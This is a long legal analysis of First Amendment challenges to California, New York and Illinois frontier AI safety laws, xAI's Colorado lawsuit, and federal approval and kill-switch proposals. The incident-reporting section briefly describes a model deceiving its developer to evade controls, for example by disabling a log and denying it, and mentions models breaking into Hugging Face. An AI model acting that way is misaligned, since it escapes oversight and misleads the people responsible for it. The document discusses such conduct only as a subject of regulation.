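A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators and its security for unreleased model weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

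The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents a marked departure from California's 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models.

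| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes it "in detail" | Describes the developer's approach |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
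| Incidents posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

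New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement naming their owners and contacts. This requirement is registration rather than approval, since neither law mentions a power to refuse a complete statement.

### Who could sue

It is unclear whether anyone has challenged any of the three laws in court. The best-known lawsuits over state AI laws are xAI's, against California's training-data law and a Colorado law. The federal government could also sue, since it has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*.

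A large frontier developer could easily show that it faces a penalty under SB 53. A smaller one might struggle, because the law's penalties apply only to large developers, even though smaller ones must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. A court might tell a smaller developer to wait until the state threatened to enforce the law in some other way.

Suing before any enforcement has another disadvantage. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a company that challenges a speech law as a whole must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. This helps a state whose law requires companies to provide both facts and judgments.

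### When a state may demand a report

Several of SB 53's duties require a developer to report to the state rather than the public. The main precedent on such reports is the Oregon drug-price case. Oregon makes a drug company report to a state agency if a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price has risen by 10% or more in a year. The company must disclose its costs, revenue and profit, and the factors behind the increase. The agency publishes most of this but has never published anything a company claimed was a trade secret, although companies had made more than 10,500 such claims by the end of 2023.

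Judges Lucy Koh and Carlos Bea disagreed in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) about whether a state could make companies give reasons for their prices. Koh, writing for the majority, saw the reasons as historical facts about a company's own decision. Oregon had told the court that a list as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. Bea thought the requirement to give reasons compelled opinions and would have applied strict scrutiny to it, though he accepted that Oregon could demand prices and sales revenue.

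The drug companies wanted strict scrutiny for every compelled report to the government unless the report was commercial speech. Oregon wanted it only for reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. Koh preferred Oregon's view. She pointed out that the companies' rule would probably subject charities' public tax returns to strict scrutiny, because those returns have nothing to do with a sale. But Oregon's law survived under either rule, so she did not decide between them.

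Developers can therefore argue that the stricter rule still applies, and California can cite Koh's reasoning only as persuasive authority. Her account of the earlier cases is more useful to the state. In her view, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the reports on children's websites and hate speech because they required subjective opinions on political questions. If later panels accept that reading, California needs to show that SB 53 does not require such opinions. If the Supreme Court agrees to hear the drug companies' appeal, its decision could change this analysis.

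### Publishing a safety framework

SB 53 requires developers to publish "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the state's definition of those risks includes loss of control. A developer that regards the idea of an AI escaping human control as science fiction would still have to publish them. It would argue that SB 53, like California's climate-risk law, makes it discuss a contested danger in a framework chosen by the state.

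California would answer that the developer describes its own policies in its own terms. The developer sets its own thresholds, picks its own mitigations and can add that it considers a danger remote. This argument is good but not enough by itself, because the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, who had upheld the social media law for much the same reason.

The state therefore also has to show that its topics are less political than those in *X Corp.*, and for most of them it can. A platform that defines hate speech takes a side in a public argument, but a developer does not when it explains who can copy its model weights, how it uses outside evaluators, or how it responds to accidents. Capability thresholds are more open to challenge, because a developer must decide what would make a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Even so, the law requires the developer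 only to state the threshold it uses, not to defend it as correct.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, which could help a state defend a disclosure law. It also reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, which a developer could cite as proof that the subject is controversial. But if federal opposition were enough to make a subject controversial, a president could weaken any state disclosure law by attacking it.

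The level of scrutiny also depends on whether a framework counts as commercial speech. A framework concerns the developer's own products, and a hospital or bank that plans to build on a model has reason to care how the developer secures and tests it. That should be enough for intermediate scrutiny, under which the state would need evidence that publication has some benefit. California has no studies like those showing that companies cut their emissions after they had to report them. The California Legislature found only that major developers already publish frameworks and that some do not report enough. The fact that developers already publish, like the voluntary climate reports, suggests both that the burden is small and that compulsion is unnecessary.

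California would probably win, with perhaps a 65% chance, though this estimate is rough and a different panel of judges could easily decide otherwise. New York's odds are slightly lower because the words "in detail" require a developer to say more and give officials more room to object that it has said too little.

All three laws also require a large developer to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. *Stolfi* comes close to resolving a challenge to this requirement, because a state that can make a drug company explain a price increase can probably also make a developer explain why it dropped a safety test.

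### Publishing risk assessments

The required summaries of risk assessments are SB 53's weakest point. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 questions about handling viruses, and it answers 140 correctly. That score is a fact about the test, but the statement that the model is unlikely to help anyone kill more than 50 people is a forecast about terrorists, laboratories and public health as well as the model. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results, which could include both the score and the forecast.

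A developer would compare the second statement to the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked as speculative and contested. It could add that a chatbot helps someone make a weapon mainly by producing text, so California is asking the developer to judge the danger of speech, as the state did with children's websites.

California has a decent reply to the comparison with the law on children's websites. The word "harmful" in that law covers a great deal of lawful expression, whereas SB 53 addresses expert-level help in making weapons of mass destruction and excludes information already available elsewhere. Much of the testing also concerns what a model does, such as breaking into a computer, rather than the text it produces.

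The comparison with the climate reports is harder to escape. California's best point is that SB 53 does not directly order a developer to assess anything. It asks for a summary of assessments that the developer has made under its own framework. But the framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, and the developer must then follow it. Together, these provisions come close to requiring an assessment and its publication. (Illinois seems to require the summaries a year before it requires the framework, so a developer without one may have nothing to summarise in 2027.)

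Under strict scrutiny, California's difficulty would be that a confidential report is less restrictive than publication. SB 53 already uses confidential reports for assessments of internal use, and a developer could argue that they would also work for models on sale. California would have to explain what publication adds, and could say that outside researchers may notice mistakes that officials miss and that customers need to know the risks of a product they are building on. Those benefits are real, but a court that demands the least restrictive means may not find them sufficient.

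The clause has perhaps a 45% chance of surviving in court. The framework duty is probably constitutional because it lets developers describe their policies in their own terms, but the summaries requirement may well be struck down because it makes them assess a contested danger. If a court struck down only the summaries requirement, the rest of SB 53 should stand, because the law has a severability clause.

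California should still raise severability early. In *Stolfi*, the drug companies' main motion attacked only one of the twelve items in Oregon's reporting duty, but the trial judge struck down all twelve because he thought the state had raised severability too late. Oregon kept the duty only because it won the appeal.

### A safer version of the weak clause

The legislature could replace the clause on risk assessments with a list of facts:

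> Before or when it releases a frontier model, a large frontier developer shall publish:
>
> (A) the name and purpose of each test of dangerous capabilities run on the model, and who ran it;
>
> (B) the version of the model tested and the date of the test;
>
> (C) the result;
>
> (D) any threshold the developer had set for the test, and whether the result reached it; and
>
> (E) any safeguard the developer adopted because of the result.
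>
> This paragraph does not require a developer to state an opinion on the likelihood of a catastrophe. A developer may add any explanation. It shall send the Office of Emergency Services, in confidence, any overall assessment of catastrophic risk it has made.

Two honest employees with the same records should give nearly identical answers to items A to D. Item E, like Oregon's law, requires a reason only for a decision that the company has already made. The forecast goes only to the state, so a challenger loses the best alternative it could have proposed. The existing right to redact would still let a developer withhold a result that might help an attacker.

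This version would survive more often, perhaps 70% of the time, but the public would learn less from it. The redraft removes the developer's own interpretation, so a reader who sees that a model got 140 questions right may not know whether to worry. A developer could also run fewer tests to have less to publish. The legislature could respond with a separate duty to test, which would regulate the developer's conduct more than its speech.

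### Reporting incidents

Incident reports are much safer. Under SB 53, a report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
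- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.

A developer would struggle to describe any of these as an opinion. Koh mentioned that medical device makers must report injuries to the federal government, and quoted an earlier judge who listed accident reports by transport companies among thousands of routine reporting rules. A judge who struck down California's version would have to explain why those rules were still lawful.

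The remaining kind is easier to attack. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to conclude and, in a sense, admit that its own model has become more dangerous. California would reply that the report is confidential and goes to an emergency agency, and that only the developer can see what the model did. The state could also remove most of the problem by requiring developers to report only the behaviour, for example that a model switched off a log and then denied doing so.

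The three kinds that involve harm have about a 90% chance of surviving, and the one about deception perhaps 75%. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines should make little difference, because they increase the burden without changing what a developer must say, and a developer can correct an early report later.

The definitions are narrow enough to miss serious events. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to tell California only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. This narrowness makes the duty cheaper to comply with and easier to defend, but the state may learn about a dangerous escape only through news reports.

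### Reporting on internal use

Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. A developer may use a powerful model for months to write code or run experiments before selling access to it. The law particularly addresses the risk of a model getting around oversight during that time.

The commercial speech doctrine hurts the state here, because a report on a model that nobody can buy gives customers no information about a transaction and so may not be commercial speech. Under the rule that the drug companies proposed in *Stolfi*, a duty to file such a report would face strict scrutiny. Keeping the report confidential would not prevent that, because the reports on children's websites were also confidential and the duty to write them still faced strict scrutiny.

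As Koh noticed, this is odd because a company would get less protection when the state requires a statement in its advertisements than when the state requires the same statement in a yearly report to an agency, even though the advertisement is the greater burden. Her preferred rule would avoid this result, and California needs that rule most for the duty on internal use.

The state might win even under strict scrutiny. Officials cannot see inside a developer's offices, and it is hard to think of a way to inform them that requires less speech than a confidential summary. A developer could suggest inspections instead, but few would prefer them. The summary also covers only assessments the developer has already made. For these reasons, the requirement has about a 70% chance of surviving, higher than for the published summaries even though the contents may be similar.

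New York should correct a drafting mistake in the RAISE Act. The act exempts reports on internal use from the state's public records law, but the exemption refers to section 1421, while the duty to report is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption to cover these reports, as the legislature must have meant. In the meantime, a developer can argue that its confidential report might become public.

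### Following the published framework

A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework. If it has written that it will not release a model until an outside evaluator has tested it, and it then releases one untested, California can seek a fine of up to $1 million for the release itself rather than for anything the developer said.

In a similar case, *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised to keep a source's name secret and then printed it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from a claim for breaking the promise, partly because they had chosen the terms themselves. A developer could point out that the newspapers made their promise voluntarily, whereas SB 53 forces it to write a framework. It could add that fines will make developers promise as little as possible. That is a sensible criticism of the policy, but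 the First Amendment does not entitle a company to small penalties for breaking its commitments.

The duty has roughly an 85% chance of surviving. The main danger is that a court could strike it down along with the duty to publish, because SB 53 orders a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework in a single sentence. But a judge could delete the publishing part and leave the rest grammatical. California's safety law would then operate mostly out of public view.

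The frameworks may also contain promises about what a model will refuse to say. A developer could argue that enforcing those promises regulates speech, and that argument is stronger than any it has against enforcing a promise to test a model or secure its weights.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is safe when it applies to marketing, because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. The ban would be harder to defend if applied to a chief executive's newspaper article dismissing the risk. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for falsely claiming to have won a military medal, and most justices refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect most such articles.

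### Independent audits

SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators. Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes.

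Hiring an auditor and opening the files is conduct rather than speech, much like the financial audits that listed companies have undergone for decades. The auditor's task under the Illinois law is also fairly modest. It must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, not whether AI might kill people. A developer could object to the cost, but ordinary economic regulation can be expensive and still be constitutional.

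The developer has a better objection to the duty to publish the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must post a redacted copy on its own website with a summary of the findings, and it presumably has to write that summary itself. The report may contain criticisms and recommendations that the developer rejects, so Illinois would be making a company distribute someone else's opinion of it.

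Illinois can answer that readers will know whose opinion it is and that the developer may publish a reply beside it. But the state could easily avoid the dispute by posting the redacted audit report, which it already receives, on its own website and dropping the developer's duty to publish it. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a state could generally publish the financial forms it collected from professional fundraisers instead of making them disclose the figures while asking for donations. Koh relied on that passage in *Stolfi*.

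The audit requirement has perhaps an 85% chance of surviving in court, and the duty to publish has about a 60% chance. Both depend on the framework duty, because if a court struck down all of it, the auditor would have very little left to check.

### Protecting whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees who warn the authorities or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the complaints to their directors every quarter.

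California's whistleblower protections barely engage the First Amendment because firing someone is conduct. It can involve words, such as a letter of dismissal, but so can almost any illegal act by a company. As the Supreme Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a ban on racial discrimination in hiring still regulates conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a sign saying only white people may apply. A court would therefore ask only whether California had a rational reason to protect whistleblowers, and the state plainly does, since few outsiders can see what happens inside a frontier developer.

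SB 53 makes retaliation claims unusually hard for developers to defend against. Once an employee shows that a protected warning probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Although this burden may be hard on a company that had a genuine reason for the dismissal, it is a rule of evidence and does not regulate speech.

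A developer could argue that disclosures to the authorities will expose its trade secrets. The law limits this risk by protecting only warnings to officials and managers, not those to journalists, and by exempting the reports from public records requests. The law makes a developer speak only by requiring it to tell staff about their rights, either by putting up a notice or by writing to them once a year. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down a federal rule that made employers display a notice about union rights, but the ruling relied mainly on a labour statute that protects employers' speech about unions. No such statute covers AI whistleblowers, and few compelled statements are more factual than an accurate description of employees' legal rights.

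The whistleblower rules have at least a 95% chance of surviving in court. If a court struck down the notice requirement, the ban on retaliation would still stand. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent rules, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

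## xAI's challenge to Colorado, and whether shaping a model is speech

California, New York and Illinois mostly let frontier developers choose their own safeguards. A law that ordered a developer to change its model would raise the separate First Amendment question of whether the choices that shape a model are speech. xAI raised that question on 9 April 2026, when it sued to block Colorado's SB 24-205.

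### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about Colorado residents, in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and healthcare. The law required developers to disclose how they dealt with bias and to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age. Each violation could cost $20,000. The law exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

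xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes value judgments at every stage of building a model. A developer selects the training data, tells human raters which answers to prefer, adds filters, and writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every query. xAI imagines a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Oklahoma City's star as the best basketball player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. Grok's own published instructions tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. xAI concludes that every choice it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act. Colorado, it says, would make it retrain or constrain Grok to promote the state's view of fairness.

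In its complaint, xAI supports this by showing that different companies' models answer differently, but some of its examples are stronger than others. In one, DeepSeek's model gives the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, which plainly reflects somebody's decision. In another, a blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get fuel for a car, and only Grok answered "drive". xAI attributes the other answers to "eco-bias", but they look more like mistakes than opinions, since the car has to be at the pump. If a court accepted that every feature of a model expresses its developer's views, it would have to treat errors as speech too.

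xAI also relied on its users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mailing foreign communist propaganda because it burdened the Americans who wanted to read it, even though the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. On this argument, the First Amendment protects Grok's answers whether or not they express anything xAI believes.

Colorado has not yet had to respond to these arguments. Its best reply would be that the law regulated decisions rather than opinions. If a bank uses Grok to rank loan applicants, the ranking is part of a lending decision, which the state can regulate. xAI also overstated what compliance required by saying that every available technique meant altering Grok's data, design or fine-tuning. The duty of care covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses", and xAI's consumer terms already forbid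 using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about credit, jobs or housing. Its business terms have no such express ban, but xAI could have added one without changing what Grok says, although it would have lost customers.

The diversity exemption was much harder to defend, because it made the lawfulness of a system depend on whether the state approved of its purpose. xAI called this viewpoint discrimination. It also argued separately that the exemption violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by favouring some racial preferences over others.

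xAI also said that the disclosures compelled it to speak on a contested subject, an argument that courts have since accepted for California's climate-risk reports. It called the law vague, asking for instance how far back "historical discrimination" goes. Finally, it said that Colorado was regulating interstate commerce, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. The law could apply, for example, if a clinic in another state used Grok to make a decision about a visiting Coloradan. That example helps xAI's case, but the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. The same decision would help California defend SB 53, which also affects business elsewhere because a developer can't easily build a separate model for Californians.

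### The Justice Department joins, and Colorado repeals the duty

On 24 April the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was its first intervention against a state AI regulation. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. This argument does not depend on whether training a model is speech.

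The judge let the government join the case the same day. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that he relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the United States join any equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important. The government probably couldn't use that Act to join a lawsuit over a frontier safety law, because such laws don't classify people by race or sex. It would have to find another legal basis for joining or file its own suit.

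Three days later, the court suspended the case and barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and it lasts until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. All the parties had requested the order, so the court did not consider who was right.

Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The new law dropped the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC. It now mostly requires notice and explanation. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* (2026) that companies using AI for important decisions must tell people so from 1 January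 2027, and must explain the AI's role after an unfavourable result.

xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to file its motion and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The rules were still an interim draft when the state held a hearing on 26 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. xAI could still attack the new notices as compelled speech. But its argument about training was mainly an argument against the duty of care, and the court may never decide it now that the duty is gone.

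### From curated feeds to chatbots

xAI's main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to order them, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices simply to get what it considers a better balance of views.

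The analogy fits some of what developers do. A company that instructs its model to present several sides of a political dispute, or to be blunt about it, is applying an editorial policy. But a platform selects posts that already exist, whereas a developer usually doesn't know what its model will say until somebody asks. Kagan also left open whether the same protection covers feeds that only give users what their past behaviour suggests they want.

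Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but raised doubts about AI. She imagined a platform that uses an AI tool both to determine which posts are "hateful" and to remove them. She wondered whether a human being with First Amendment rights would have made any expressive choice about a particular post. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, asked a similar question about algorithms that even their programmers do not fully understand.

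Barrett's question also applies to training. In one common method, people rank a model's answers according to the developer's written guidance. In another, which xAI's complaint also mentions, a second AI model does the ranking. The more of this work a developer hands to AI, the harder it is to call a particular answer the developer's own message. A system prompt written by employees is much better evidence of an editorial choice.

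A federal judge in Florida took up Barrett's doubts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

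The ruling is useful to a state, but it did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. It came before either side had presented evidence, and it does not bind other judges. It also concerned a claim for compensation under general law, not a statute about what models may say. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there will be no appeal.

The 2026 rulings in xAI's own cases have not settled the question either. The decision on California's training-data law concerned what a developer must disclose, not what its model produces. A Minnesota case came closer. In July xAI challenged the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which alters pictures of people to show realistic intimate parts that were not in the original. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited to sue until nearly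 three months after the law was signed and only days before it took effect. He did not discuss whether xAI would probably win on the merits. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found the balance of equities "heavily in favor of the state".

The judge found no irreparable harm even though xAI had raised a free-speech claim, which is a warning to frontier developers. xAI has appealed, so an appeals court could soon consider whether a state may prohibit a model from generating a particular kind of content. The court could also avoid that question by agreeing that xAI sued too late.

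### Whose speech is a model's answer?

The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made the main case for protecting AI output as speech in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that an AI program has no rights of its own, but argue that the company that built it may be speaking through it, at least where the company has trained it to follow particular policies. Users have a right to receive information, and they also use AI to produce their own speech. For example, if a candidate drafts a campaign leaflet with a chatbot, a law against the draft restricts the candidate's speech.

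Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Unlike video game designers, who create a game's story, developers build a chatbot to be able to say almost anything, including things that neither they nor the user ever thought of or would endorse. A person who asks it a question is no more the author of the answer than if they had asked another person. Salib would still protect AI as a tool that helps people speak and learn, but under a test less demanding than strict scrutiny.

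Each position fits some answers better than others. DeepSeek's answer about Taiwan looks like a message that someone decided to send. Salib's argument is more convincing when a model gives a user a recipe for a virus even though its developer trained it to refuse. The developer can hardly claim that an answer it tried to prevent is its own message. The only serious basis for protection is then the user's right to receive the recipe, and a court is likely to give that right less weight when the information could kill thousands of people.

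Developers also have a reason to be cautious about claiming that a chatbot's answers are their own speech, because that would make it easier for someone the chatbot defames to hold them responsible. A company that claimed authorship of an answer to challenge a state regulation would find it difficult to deny authorship in a defamation suit.

### Testing a model

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois contain no general duty to test a model and reduce its dangers. California's legislature passed a bill with such a duty, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

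If a state adopted one, the testing part should be fairly safe from a free-speech challenge. A developer that asks its model 200 questions about viruses and records the answers has not published anything or changed what the model tells customers, so the exercise is closer to a crash test than to an editorial. A duty to test leaves editorial decisions to the developer, even though xAI could argue that evaluating a model is part of an editorial process.

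The legal risk of a testing requirement comes from what the state makes the developer look for. To avoid the legal problems of California's law on children's websites, a state should require tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking, rather than for harmful content in general. It should also keep any duty to publish the results separate from the duty to test. A testing duty written this way has perhaps a 90% chance of surviving in court.

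### Three orders to change a model

Whether a mitigation requirement would survive in court is harder to predict, because it depends on what the developer has to change. The table compares three orders a state might give. The percentages are rough estimates for a carefully drafted law.

| Order to the developer | If the model's output is protected speech | If it is not | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
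| Make the model express the state's view of fairness | Strict scrutiny, which the state would almost certainly fail | Still vulnerable, because the state is imposing a viewpoint | 5% |
| Make it refuse instructions for building a pathogen | Probably strict scrutiny, which a narrow law could pass | The state needs only a rational reason | 75% |
| Stop it from breaking into computers | At most intermediate scrutiny, because the law targets an act | The state needs only a rational reason | 95% |

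Suppose the fairness order required every chatbot to say that racial preferences in hiring are just. The state would be putting its own opinion into a product that people consult about politics, and the Supreme Court has rejected compelled opinions since 1943, when it held that schools could not make children salute the flag. Salib's theory would not clearly save the order, because users could complain that the state was manipulating the answers they receive. The Court also held in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) that a government may not favor one side even within a category of speech that it could ban entirely. An order that chatbots call racial preferences unjust would fail for the same reasons.

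SB 24-205 did not require Grok to give any particular answer about fairness, and it affected tools for ranking job applicants much as ordinary discrimination law does. xAI's argument was strongest where the law might have changed how Grok answered questions about race, and weakest where Grok only sorted CVs.

The **pathogen** order also restricts a model's output because of its content. But the state would not be objecting to an opinion, and few interests are more compelling, so the dispute would be about whether the order is narrowly tailored. A ban on "dangerous biology" would block textbooks and vaccine research. The order should therefore cover only detailed help that is not already easy to find, and let developers make exceptions for verified laboratories. A developer could argue that the state should punish people who make weapons instead of restricting information. That argument is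 usually right in free-speech cases, but here the punishment would come too late if the pathogen had already been released.

The most useful precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court applied a demanding standard and still upheld a federal ban on giving designated terrorist groups expert advice or training, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. A limit on instruction can therefore survive demanding review. A state could not rely on the case completely, because the Court deferred to Congress and the president on national security, and because the ban applied to known terrorist groups, while a pathogen order would cover every user, nearly all of them harmless.

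xAI's broad theory would cause trouble here. Its complaint lists filters against instructions for weapons of mass destruction among the guardrails through which developers make value judgments. If every such choice is an expressive act, an order to install the filter changes the developer's speech just as an order about fairness does. A judge who noticed this might well prefer a narrower theory that protects a developer's choices about opinions and ideas without treating every safety setting as an editorial.

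Breaking into a computer is different because the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing what the model produces. An AI agent that steals a password does so by sending commands to a machine. A person who typed the same commands would have no free-speech defence to a charge of hacking. A state could therefore require a developer to monitor its agents, restrict their internet access and train them not to enter systems without permission.

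A rule against harmful conduct is allowed to burden speech incidentally, which answers the developer's possible objection that such training could also change how the model talks. In *Associated Press v. NLRB* (1937), the Supreme Court applied labour law to a news agency that had dismissed an editor for union activity, even though the law limited the agency's choice of who edited its news. The agency remained free to publish what it liked. Similarly, a developer under an order about hacking could still let its model discuss computer crime, criticise the law or explain famous attacks.

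The boundary is less clear when a model explains to a user how to break into a particular hospital's network. The model has not broken in itself, so the case resembles the pathogen order, and the state would have to show that it had not also restricted ordinary security research. A legislature could put the duty to control agents and the duty to refuse to give such instructions in separate clauses, so that the first could survive if a court struck down the second.

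Many legislators would prefer a single duty to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm. xAI attacked the same phrase in Colorado's law as vague, but courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations. Colorado's definition of the harm was a greater problem because it included a contested view of which discrimination is acceptable. A frontier law that defined the harm as mass deaths or major cyberattacks would avoid that problem. A developer could still challenge the duty if the state used it to demand a particular refusal. Under *Moody*, however, it would struggle to have the whole duty struck down in advance, because so many applications would involve models' actions rather than their expression.

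## Government approval before release

An approval rule lets the government decide when a developer can release a model, while a rule that requires the developer to test the model, or train it to refuse certain requests, leaves that decision to the developer. No act of Congress expressly requires approval for AI models, but several members proposed some form of approval requirement in 2026, and in June the Trump administration used export law to much the same effect.

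### Who could block a model, and when

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing. He announced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.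 Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halts would start almost immediately. That power would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Other proposals give courts a larger role. Under an early version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk.

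The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

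| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unacceptable danger; in an emergency, serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary |
| Early FRONTIER Act | A verifier's finding that the model is too dangerous | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, if the government proves it |
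| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies | Homeland Security |

The last column matters most under the First Amendment because courts are especially suspicious of letting officials stop speech without first persuading a judge.

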